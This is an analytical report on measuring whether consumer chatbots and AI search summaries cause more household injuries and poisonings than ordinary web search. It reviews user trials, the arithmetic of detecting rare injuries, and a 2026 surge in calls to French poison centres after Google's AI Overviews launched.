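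An accident study could lose participants in the same way. People who ask a chatbot about everything may refuse to spend a month without one, and it is hard to guess whether they are at higher or lower risk than other users. Short sessions with set tasks avoid most of these refusals, but they also miss induced acts.

One partial solution is to give participants a goal instead of a hazard. A researcher could ask them to plan a way to eat less salt, get rid of a smell in the bathroom or sleep better, and then have experts count the risky acts in each plan. If chatbot users' plans contain more risky acts than search users' plans, the difference estimates how many the chatbot induced, minus any it talked people out of. No one has to carry out the plan, and the debriefing can explain what was wrong with it.

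A more realistic but more expensive approach is to find people who rarely use chatbots, give a random half of them a free subscription for several months, and ask everyone the same questions each week about what they have tried at home. Asking both groups is essential, because chatbot logs alone would reveal risky acts in only one of them. Even a large study of this kind will probably miss rare acts. If a chatbot leads one user in 10,000 to do something as unusual as eating bromide, a study with 1,000 people in the chatbot group has about a 90% chance of seeing no case.

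## What experiments comparing search and chat have found

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which some people ask a chatbot about leftovers and others use a search engine. Similar experiments on illness, health services and shopping at least show what people do with a chatbot's answers, including its wrong ones.

### Chatbots against people's usual sources

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe the most useful of these trials in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as though the participant were the patient. Every scenario included irrelevant details about habits and medical history. Participants chose one of five next steps, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three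 doctors had agreed on the best step for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. The trial therefore compares language models with the sources people would choose themselves, which is close to how marginal harm is defined.

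When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the control group was less than 1.76 times as likely to succeed. By implication, somewhat under half of its answers named a relevant condition.

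None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing what to do next. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time.

The next step a person takes matters more for injuries than the name of the condition, because someone who wrongly blames a migraine but still goes to hospital will get treatment. But the trial does not show that chatbots and ordinary sources are equally safe. With 600 answers per group, the confidence interval for each comparison extends nearly 6 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so the trial could have missed a difference large enough to matter. Knowing the reason for a decision also has some value, because a person who learns why turkey becomes unsafe when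 left on the table can apply the same rule to rice.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often the models had mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
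| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants left important details out of their first message to the model. Seven of them mentioned more symptoms later, unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

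Even more information was lost when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in Britain an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed errors and redirected the conversation. One held back a symptom and used it to test the model's suggestions.

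Poor communication with the chatbot cannot be the whole explanation, because its advice can fail to help even when it has all the facts. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to judge how urgently a case needed care, showed them advice obtained beforehand, and asked again. ChatGPT's advice did not improve accuracy, which was 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Advice from Ada, an app designed for assessing symptoms, raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so people who read its advice were nearly as accurate as the app itself.

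Kopka and colleagues did not test why Ada helped and ChatGPT didn't. In their interviews, some people complained of generic replies or too much information, so a short, definite answer may be easier to use than several paragraphs. ChatGPT may also have been only slightly better at triage than its users, which would limit how much it could improve their decisions. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, language models' accuracy at triage ranged from 58% to 76% across studies, and that of unaided people from 47% to 62%.

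### Why simulated users gave the wrong answer

Trials with people are slow, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, with GPT-4o playing a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time. Both figures were well above those for real participants using the same chatbots.

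The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. Simulated and human scores were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for the next step. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients either always succeeded or always failed, whereas real people's results varied much more. A likely reason is that one model playing every patient describes the same case in much the same way each time, while people's descriptions range from six words to a careful paragraph.

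Exam questions were no better a guide to how well people did when using a model. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from a widely used medical exam set. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. An answer audit that uses complete, well-worded questions could overstate a chatbot's safety in the same way.

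Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the trial suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. Models that ask better questions could reduce the first loss of information, and some tests now reward such questions. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, the best reply to a vague description of symptoms may be a few targeted questions and a brief precaution. Only another trial with people can establish whether they then act more safely.

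### Finding services and choosing cars

*Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025) reports a smaller trial in which 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, were randomly assigned to use either the chatbot Microsoft Copilot or Google to find health services and benefits for people in rural areas. Average accuracy across the eight tasks was almost the same, at 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google.

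Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks. For example, 84% of them named the correct service for applying for aged care, compared with 58% of Google users. But they seemed to do worse at finding contact details. 64% gave a correct telephone number for a helpline, compared with 79% of Google users, and 53% correctly identified a nearby mental health centre, compared with 69%. The trial was so small that either difference could be due to chance. If real, they would be worrying, because a person who has swallowed the wrong tablet needs the right number for the poison line.

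The scoring probably favoured Copilot, because participants earned points for correct information and lost none for wrong information, and the typical Copilot user's answer was more than twice as long. This scoring is reasonable for a search for services, but with medicines or cleaning products, one wrong addition could cause an injury. However, the trial may have understated how well better chatbots perform, since it used a free version of Copilot from late 2024, and the paid tools Simmich tested beforehand were substantially more accurate.

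The clearest evidence on speed comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, in which 90 Americans chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. About half of the participants used a search engine, and the rest used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered one question at a time. The GPT-3.5 group averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, and the search group averaged 3.4 minutes. On four routine choices, the groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%.

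In the fifth choice, the tool was often wrong about one of the cars. Of the people using the search engine, 93% chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the tool. Thirty of the 51 people using the tool asked it a single question. It gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 accepted it. Eleven people broke the problem into four or more questions, and all of them chose correctly. People who had used the tool rated its reliability as highly as the search group rated the search engine's.

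The tool mistakenly gave the cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task specified seats down. The number was correct, but for the wrong situation. A chatbot would make the same kind of error if it gave the rule for turkey straight from the oven to someone whose turkey has been out since lunch.

The experiment took place in spring 2023, according to the published version of the study, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), and current assistants would rarely make that mistake. The tool also couldn't hold a conversation or search the web. Users' willingness to stop after one plausible answer may have changed less. In a larger experiment, described in NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, 1,503 Americans chose smartphones or theme parks with ChatGPT or Google as their main tool, and could also visit other websites. The ChatGPT users visited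 fewer websites but chose just as well, according to a summary in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, so checking less may do no harm when the answers are right.

### How often a chatbot can be wrong and still help

To judge whether people would be better off with a chatbot, an analyst needs to know what they do both when it is right and when it is wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some saw an answer from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time by design, and others saw no AI answer. Everyone could look things up elsewhere. People without AI reported using the internet for 93% of questions, so they serve as a search group. People who saw plain AI answers reported using it for only 19%.

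| | With plain AI answers | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 64.7% |

Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. If e is the share of questions that the AI gets wrong, the overall change in accuracy is

(1 − e) × 10.6 − e × 31.7

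If the AI is wrong half the time, people would be right about 10.6 percentage points less often with it than without it, which is close to the difference that Kim and colleagues reported. The AI would make no difference at an error rate of about 25%. At an error rate of 10%, people would be right about 6 points more often with the AI.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way. They might trust it more, and so miss more of its errors. Even if everybody always accepted its answer, the AI would still break even at about 25%, because blind trust also makes people benefit more from correct answers. But if the AI's errors are more dangerous than the ones people make on their own, it has to be right more often to compensate.

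These results look better for chatbots than those of Bean and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks differed. Kim's participants read a yes or no to the exact question they had to answer, without having to describe anything to the AI or choose among several suggestions.

Yazan and colleagues found, as Kim did, that people accepted wrong answers even when they could easily check other sources. They gave 199 people a chatbot that was right on three of six factual questions, and recorded which other websites they visited. Some people always checked and others never did, depending more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer they were given. People who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose whether and where to check, so this does not prove that asking a second AI helps. *Blending Queries and Conversations*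 (2025), a study of people using web search and chat, also found no significant link between trying to verify an answer and getting it right.

An estimate of marginal harm should therefore not assume that people will catch a chatbot's mistakes just because they can easily search Google. The same people are also likely to skip checking each time, so a chatbot's errors may mostly affect them.

### Tone, warnings and disclaimers

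Developers can try to make people check more by changing how the chatbot words its answers. In Kim's experiment, the AI began half of its answers to one group with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". This group got 72.8% of questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no expressions of uncertainty. An impersonal version ("There is uncertainty, but") had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. On questions the AI got wrong, even people who saw the personal version did much worse than people without AI.

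Marking the doubtful part of an answer can work better. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a measurement red when the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult choice, accuracy rose from 26% with no colours to 53% with red alone, and to 58% when high-probability measurements were also coloured green. Most people who saw the colours asked at least one more question before deciding.

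Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, got much less encouraging results. They showed 192 people AI answers to medical questions with no uncertainty marked, with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, with a score for each step of the reasoning, or with doubtful words highlighted. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more, and scores for each step made them less likely to check other sources. No version reliably improved accuracy.

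The two experiments probably disagree because the warnings differed in quality. Spatharioti and colleagues set up the difficult task so that the tool's mistakes tended to come with low confidence, so the red marks fell on the errors. Villavicencio and colleagues used a model's confidence without selecting for good warnings. Models are often confident when they are wrong, and a wrong answer with nothing highlighted effectively reassures users that it is right.

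A disclaimer that appears under every answer also doesn't show which answers are wrong. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and feverish children. Disclaimers made people more willing to seek a second opinion in some conversations but not others. Tone made little difference, and people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

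Accuracy mattered much more. People trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale. Still, between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the conversation, agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. The highest figure was for a headache with disturbed vision, which can be an emergency.

This is weak evidence about cause and effect. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and they showed everyone the conversations in the same order. They classified the advice themselves, without a clinician's check, and asked only what people would do. They also had no search group. Yazan and colleagues did assign tone at random, and found that when the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with a warm one than with a neutral one. Their questions were trivia, so a friendly tone may matter less when someone's health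 is at stake.

### An old worry, and what remains untested

Researchers were studying the dangers of conversational advice before ChatGPT. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) had people ask Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant about medical problems and then decide what to do. A follow-up, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, cites an evaluation of queries about medicines and emergencies in which 29% could have led to harm, and 16% to death, if the user had acted on the advice. But the 2018 experiment had no search group, so we can't tell whether the same people would have made safer decisions with Google search. The voice assistants of 2018 also worked differently from today's chatbots, so their error rates are now only of historical interest.

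| Study | Groups | Outcome | AI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Three chatbots; usual sources | Conditions named; next step | Models from 2024 | Chatbot users named fewer conditions; no significant difference in next step |
| Simmich | Copilot; Google | Finding health services | Free Copilot, late 2024 | Copilot better on two of eight tasks |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | AI search tool; search engine | Choosing a car | GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | AI users twice as fast; 47% right against 93% where the tool tended to err |
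| Kim and colleagues | AI answers with and without hedging; no AI | Medical yes-or-no questions | Fictional system, published 2024 | AI helped when right and hurt more when wrong |
| Kopka and colleagues | ChatGPT; Ada; no search group | Urgency of a case | March 2024 | Ada improved decisions; ChatGPT did not |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm chatbot; neutral chatbot; all could search | Factual questions | Answers set by the researchers, published 2026 | Many accepted wrong answers, especially from the warm chatbot |
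| Villavicencio and colleagues | Four ways of showing uncertainty | Medical questions | GPT-4o mini | No reliable gain in accuracy |
| Denecke and Gabarron | One group; no search | Trust and intentions | Written conversations, 2025 | Accuracy mattered most; disclaimers had mixed effects |
| Bickmore and colleagues | Three voice assistants; no search group | Choosing what to do about a medical problem | 2018 | No comparison with search possible |

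There appears to be no published trial that compares a 2026 chatbot with a search engine when ordinary people use them. There also seem to be no such trials, with a model of any age, on household chemicals, food safety, repairs or medicine doses, and none of the studies in the table covers foraging. Recruitment costs are probably not the reason. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, although building the platform and paying doctors to write and check scenarios would add to that.

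### From illness to accidents

The triage findings apply most directly to what people do after an accident. Someone who has swallowed the wrong tablet or breathed in fumes must decide whether to stay at home, call for advice or go to hospital, much as Bean's participants did. The match is imperfect because all ten of Bean's scenarios were illnesses, such as pneumonia, gallstones and hay fever. After an accident, people usually know what happened, so the result on choosing what to do next is more relevant than the result on naming conditions.

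The findings are a weaker guide to questions people ask beforehand, such as whether the turkey is still safe to eat. Bean's participants all knew they were dealing with a medical problem, while the turkey's owner may not know which facts to mention. But the chatbot needs only one or two facts about the turkey, rather than a list of symptoms, so a single good question could prevent most of the loss.

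Chatbots may also be more useful before an accident. The models in Bean's trial chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time by themselves, which limited how much they could help. Many questions about accidents have a well-established answer, like the two-hour rule for leftovers, that many people don't know and models are likely to give correctly. A chatbot could therefore improve decisions about leftovers even though it did not improve decisions about chest pain. The same reasoning would not extend to identifying a wild mushroom or judging an old electrical installation from a description, because the description may leave out facts the chatbot needs.

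People's motives differ too. Someone with a worrying symptom mostly wants to find out what it is, but someone asking whether a turkey is safe wants to eat it, and may word the question to get permission. Such wording can affect a chatbot's advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the study described earlier, found that the advice in borderline cases changed when a friend or relative played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care. Saying "it smells fine" could have a similar effect on advice about food, though a search engine also tends to give people what they ask for.

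The comparison also depends on how good the alternative to the chatbot is. Bean's control group could use the NHS website, which many British people already know and trust, and which is written for these decisions. Someone wondering whether two cleaning products are safe together may have no familiar site to turn to, and may land on a forum or a shop's blog. The control group's advantage could therefore shrink or reverse for household hazards, or in countries without a well-known public source of advice.

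For now, an analyst can reasonably assume that people will leave out important facts, that many will accept a plausible wrong answer, and that they will check less when a chatbot has already answered. The trials do not show whether chatbot users would hurt themselves more or less often than search users, or by how much.

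## Looking for an effect in injury and poisoning data

Injury records count people who were hurt, whereas audits count unsafe answers and experiments count unsafe choices. If chatbots cause many accidents, the number of accidents should have risen as chatbots spread. That rise would be hard to detect, because serious accidents are rare and chatbots play a part in only some of them. AI can also change how many accidents people report, as French poison centres found in summer 2026.

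### The arithmetic of rare injuries

Suppose a developer follows up 1,000 conversations about household hazards and finds that nobody was injured. If the true injury rate is p, the chance of finding no injuries in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a developer sees no injuries in 1,000 conversations, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.3% for the injury rate. If the base rate is 1 in 100,000, the true rate could be 300 times as high and the developer would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no injuries.

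To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 conversations without an injury. But if users were injured at exactly that rate, there would be about three injuries in 300,000 conversations, and the assistant would fail this test 95% of the time.

Comparing two groups takes even more people. The formula for the size of an experiment also works for injuries. If 1 in 100,000 people are injured with search and 2 in 100,000 with the assistant, each group needs

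n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00001 + 0.00002) ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 2,350,000

people. Of these, about 24 would be injured in the search group and 47 in the assistant group. No researcher will recruit 4.7 million people, but the largest chatbot companies have far more users than that. What they lack is the outcomes, since few people return from hospital and tell the chatbot what happened. A company could ask users for permission to link their conversations to medical records, but the people who agreed might be more careful than the rest.

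### How dilution hides an effect

Public injury records have the opposite problem. They contain the outcomes, but they mix people who asked a chatbot with people who did not. Suppose that 10% of poisonings involve an assistant that raises the risk by 20%. The total then rises by only 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. The number of cases needed in each of two periods to detect this is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1.02) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 40,000

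provided that nothing else changes. If the assistant is involved in 1% of poisonings instead of 10%, the total rises by 0.2%, and the number needed grows to about 4 million.

The next table applies the same formula to some real records. Its last column assumes that 10% of cases involve an assistant.

| Record | Cases a year | Smallest detectable rise from one year to the next | How much the assistant would have to raise the risk |
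|---|---|---|---|
| All human exposures reported to US poison centres | 2.09 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| Serious outcomes of accidental exposures in those data | About 4,900 | 6% | 57% |
| Calls to French poison centres about drain unblockers | About 1,500 | 10% | 105% |
| Deaths in France from carbon monoxide at home | About 20 | 110% | 1,100% |

The calculation allows only for chance, so the first row overstates the power of the American data. Reports of poisoning also change from year to year for reasons such as new products, a hot summer or a publicity campaign. In Switzerland, calls to the poison line usually grow by 2% to 4% a year, according to Swissinfo's *Calls to Switzerland’s poison hotline on the rise* (2026). A 2% effect of AI would be indistinguishable from changes of that size, however many cases the record contained. The calculation also treats cases as independent, but several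 can have the same cause, as when a family eats a contaminated turkey.

### What the records contain

US poison centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, including 2.1 million human exposures and 285,736 requests for information (America's Poison Centers, 2026). An exposure is any contact with something that might be poisonous, so a child licking a harmless crayon counts. The centres' database is updated in near real time, which makes it useful for spotting sudden changes, but it is less useful for counting injuries because it includes only cases in which somebody contacted a centre.

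Counts of the same type of injury can differ widely between records. *Toxicovigilance Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026), a report by Anses, the French agency that coordinates poisoning monitoring, compares several records of bee, wasp and hornet stings between 2014 and 2023. Poison centres received 6,022 calls about stings, about 90 of which concerned severe cases. Emergency departments recorded 179,141 visits, or about 30 for every call. Stings also led to 18,213 hospital stays, about 2,400 of which involved intensive care.

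Hospital surveillance can record injuries even when nobody telephoned for help. In the United States, the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which supplied the injury reports behind ASIMOV, uses records from a sample of emergency departments to estimate national totals. Each record includes a short description of the accident and the product involved. NEISS is therefore better suited to burns from a repaired socket than to food poisoning, and it misses people who were hurt but stayed at home. Death certificates cover almost every death, but accidental deaths from any one kind of advice are probably too few to reveal a change, and suicides are sometimes misclassified as accidents.

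None of these three American records appears to have a standard field for whether the person consulted AI. A nurse or doctor may mention a chatbot in the notes, but usually only if the patient brings it up. Searching the notes for "ChatGPT" would find some cases to investigate, but it could not measure a trend, because staff will mention chatbots more often as their interest in them grows.

Poison centres could fix part of this problem with little effort by asking callers what they consulted beforehand. They should ask everyone, including callers whose exposure turns out to be harmless, because otherwise nobody can tell whether AI users are overrepresented among the serious cases.

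Poisoning records are also hard to interpret because AI may affect how often people report poisonings as well as how often poisonings happen. The number of recorded cases is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and people report 30% of them, so a poison centre receives 300 calls. If an assistant then prevents 100 incidents and persuades people to report 60% of the rest, the centre receives 540 calls, an 80% increase, although incidents have fallen by 10%. If an assistant wrongly reassured people instead, recorded cases would fall while more people came to harm.

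### The French surge

Google introduced AI Overviews, its AI search summaries, in the United States in May 2024 and in nine European countries in March 2025. France did not get them until 22 July 2026, when Google also launched AI Mode, its conversational search tool, there, according to PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026).

French poison centres received many more calls at about the same time. Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, gives the increase at four centres for July and August. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, dated the launch to 23 July and said that increases in the centre's activity since then had reached more than 100%.

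The two-month figures probably understate any jump, because 21 of the 62 days came before the launch. The third column below shows the implied rise after 22 July, assuming calls were at their normal level until then.

| Centre | Rise in July and August | Rise after the launch, if there was none before | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille | 78% | 118% | 140% |
| Bordeaux | 51% | 77% | – |
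| Lyon | 33% | 50% | – |
| Toulouse | 22% | 33% | 250–300 calls a day, up from about 100 |

*Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) gives the later figure for Toulouse. Either calls in Toulouse grew enormously after August, or the two reports counted different things.

Many callers were in no danger. They asked about a yogurt one day past its date, or a salad that had contained a slug. Langrand said that people mentioned consulting Google or ChatGPT in at least half of calls. Some apologised for calling about something that seemed minor to them, and said the AI had frightened them and given them the number.

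These accounts make it likely that AI caused a good part of the surge. If calls doubled, half of them are extra, which matches the share of callers who mentioned AI. That match is weak evidence, though, because once AI summaries appear at the top of Google's results, many people who would have called anyway will also have read one.

The timing points to Google more than to ChatGPT, which had been available in France for years. This means that web search, the baseline for estimating marginal harm, has changed. A French person who searches the web instead of asking a chatbot is now probably more likely to end up speaking to a toxicologist than they were in June 2026. AI Mode complicates the comparison because it is a kind of chatbot and launched on the same day as the summaries.

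### Harm from too many warnings

These figures don't show that more people were poisoned. A summary that tells someone to call about a slug may contain no false statements, and the caller isn't harmed, but the call puts other people at risk by making them wait.

Katharina Von Fabeck, who runs the Marseille centre, told Agence France-Presse that it has a single phone line, which emergency and intensive-care doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. Waits used to be short, but the centre now gets 40 calls an hour between 6:30 and 10 p.m., and the phone rings all night, when only one staff member is on duty. She warned that delays could have serious consequences for patients whose lives are at risk. None of the press reports describes a patient harmed by a delay.

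Waiting times grow faster than the number of calls. Suppose one person answers the phone, and calls arrive at random and last ten minutes on average. Under the simplest standard model of a queue, the average wait is five minutes with two calls an hour and 20 minutes with four, because doubling the calls makes it much more likely that several people ring during the same conversation. At the evening peak in Marseille, 40 ten-minute calls an hour would keep nearly seven people talking without a break, though calls about slugs are probably shorter than that.

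Experiments on chatbots would miss this kind of harm. If researchers randomly gave half the people in Marseille AI summaries and the other half ordinary search, both groups would still call the same line. A delay would hurt people in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the harm. The definition of marginal harm used here also excludes it, because the coma patient never asked an assistant anything. Analysts should estimate injuries from delays separately and report them next to marginal harm.

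The centres are considering several remedies, including a recorded message asking callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. That would shorten the queue, but some dangerous poisonings cause few symptoms at first. A paracetamol overdose, for instance, can damage the liver before the person feels very ill. Doctors are therefore reluctant to discourage calls, according to *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* (Antipov, 2026). In October, the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for an extra €2 million a year.

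Another remedy is for the AI to recommend a call less often. French toxicologists wrote to Google and to the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant, but had received no reply by late November.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people ask an assistant about something they have swallowed, and 100 of them need help. If the assistant refers everybody, it generates 10,000 calls. A more selective assistant that refers 99 of the 100 who need help and a fifth of the others generates 2,079 calls but misses one person. The selective assistant is safer if removing nearly 8,000 calls from the queue prevents more than one equally serious injury. Developers cannot work this out from their own logs, which show the missed person but not what happened to others in the queue. An assistant could also miss fewer people and generate fewer calls by asking what the person swallowed, how much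 and when.

Unnecessary warnings may also lead people to ignore necessary ones. A caller who hears that the slug was harmless might not bother to ring next time, or the conversation might leave them better informed and more willing to call. The French centres could find out which happens by following up a sample of callers.

### Other explanations for the surge

AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The launch was during the summer holidays, when children are at home and people spend more time outdoors. In the sting data that Anses examined, wasp stings occurred from June to September and hornet stings from July to October. If the centres compared July and August with the same months of 2025, an ordinary summer would not produce a rise, but an unusually hot one could. Mushroom season may have added to the autumn figures.

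Google launched the features throughout France at once, yet the reported rise was more than three times as large in Marseille as in Toulouse. Marseille seems to have had roughly 100 calls a day before the surge, or about 6,000 in two months, so chance would normally change its total by only a few percent. Something local must have contributed, such as a change in how a centre counts calls, or a shortage of doctors in August.

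Congested phone lines can also inflate the figures. People who can't get through call again, and a centre that counts calls will record each attempt. A modest increase in worried people could then produce a huge increase in recorded calls. Counting distinct callers would remove this effect.

The published figures cover only five of the eight French centres, and journalists may have concentrated on those with the largest increases. The centres are also asking for money, which gives them a reason to publicise the surge. Their numbers may still be right, but daily counts from all eight would be more convincing.

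Nothing comparable appears in other countries' annual figures. In the United States, human exposures increased only slightly in 2024, the year AI Overviews arrived. Budaraju (2025), in *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe*, lists Switzerland and Belgium among the nine countries that got them in March 2025. Tox Info Suisse, the Swiss poison centre, gave 44,736 consultations that year, 4.6% more than in 2024, which was slightly above the usual growth. Belgian calls about exposures rose by 1.33%, according to Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026). Sweden was not on Google's list, but its poison centre, Giftinformationscentralen (2026), answered nearly 5% more questions in 2025. The Swiss increase is therefore weak evidence of an effect.

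France could still be different. At first, Google offered the summaries in Belgium only in English, and in all nine countries only to signed-in adults. By July 2026, the summaries may also have appeared for more questions and recommended calling more readily. The Belgian centre did notice some calls prompted by AI in 2025. It described some of these referrals as very apt, while others involved no risk of poisoning. Belgium has since changed its poison centre's website to help with the problem, but Von Fabeck said it was too early to know whether this had worked.

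### The analysis that France still needs

France has most of the data needed to settle the matter. Its eight centres code their calls in a shared database, and a separate network called OSCOUR records visits to emergency departments. An analyst could use them for an interrupted time series, which estimates what would have happened without the launch by extending the earlier trend. A simple version is

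log(expected calls) = a + b × week + c × launched + d × weeks since launch + seasonal terms

The analyst would fit this model to weekly counts from at least three earlier years as well as the weeks after the launch. The coefficient b measures the growth that was under way before the launch. "Launched" is 0 before 22 July 2026 and 1 afterwards, so c measures the sudden jump at the launch, and d measures any change in growth after it. If c were 0.41, calls would have jumped by 51%. The seasonal terms account for holidays, summer and the mushroom season. Calls in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so the analyst has to allow for this when calculating the uncertainty.

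The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, and daily counts are a good way to check this. If calls jumped within days of 22 July in all eight centres, few explanations other than Google's launch would fit. If calls had been climbing since early June, the launch would look much less important. The main analysis should stop before 26 November, when the Agence France-Presse report appeared, because news coverage may have prompted people to call or mention AI.

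Comparison countries can account for changes that affected much of Europe, such as a heatwave or a new version of ChatGPT. Suppose calls rose by 51% in Bordeaux and by 4% in Switzerland over the same weeks. Dividing 1.51 by 1.04 gives 1.45, so the launch would account for a 45% rise. This assumes that calls in the two places would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which the analyst can check against previous years. Germany would be a valuable comparison because its seven centres receive about 300,000 calls a year, but its data are harder to use. According to BfR's *Das Deutsche Vergiftungsregister*, nobody had combined and analysed the centres' cases nationally before a new register planned for 2026.

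To find out whether more people were poisoned, the analyst should run the same model separately for calls about harmless exposures, calls about serious poisonings, and hospital admissions. Toxicologists should grade severity from the notes without knowing the date of the call. The analyst should report the number of serious cases as well as their share of calls, because more harmless calls lower that share.

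| Harmless calls | Serious calls | Hospital admissions for accidental poisoning | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | More worry, but no more poisoning |
| Up | Up | Flat | People report more of the serious cases |
| Up | Flat | Down | The additional calls prevent injuries |
| Up | Up | Up | More poisonings, or worse outcomes because of delays |

The analyst would need the time each caller waited, the number who gave up, and the time from poisoning to treatment to distinguish the two possibilities in the last row. If delays are the cause, outcomes should be worst for people poisoned during the busiest hours, whereas outcomes should depend less on how busy the hour was if the cause is the AI's advice.

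Hospital admissions are a better measure of injury than calls to poison lines, but AI can also change the number of admissions without changing the number of injuries. A worried person may go straight to hospital, and an overloaded poison line may send more people there. Intensive care admissions and deaths are less susceptible to these effects, but they are rarer. With 1,000 hospital admissions in each period, an analyst could reliably detect only a rise of 13% or more.

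### Launches in different places

When a company launches a product in some countries before others, it creates a natural experiment. Researchers can compare injuries in the countries that have the product with injuries in those that do not yet have it. The main assumptions are that injuries would have followed parallel trends without the product, and that the company did not choose its launch dates for reasons connected with injuries.

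France fits the second condition well. *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026), a press release by CPA, GESTE and SPIIL, three French trade associations for publishers and online marketing, says that the launch was very probably delayed by Google's commitments over payments to publishers, a reason unrelated to poisoning. It also says that the industry discovered the features at the same time as the public. Poison centres are therefore unlikely to have prepared for them.

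An even closer comparison is possible at the Swiss border, where from March 2025 until July 2026 Google offered summaries in French in Geneva but not in the French towns a few kilometres away. Whether people saw them depended on their location, not their account's country. Researchers could compare emergency visits for accidental poisoning on the two sides, before and after each launch. Many people live in France and work in Geneva, so they would have seen the summaries at work but not at home, which would make the two sides more alike and probably hide part of the effect.

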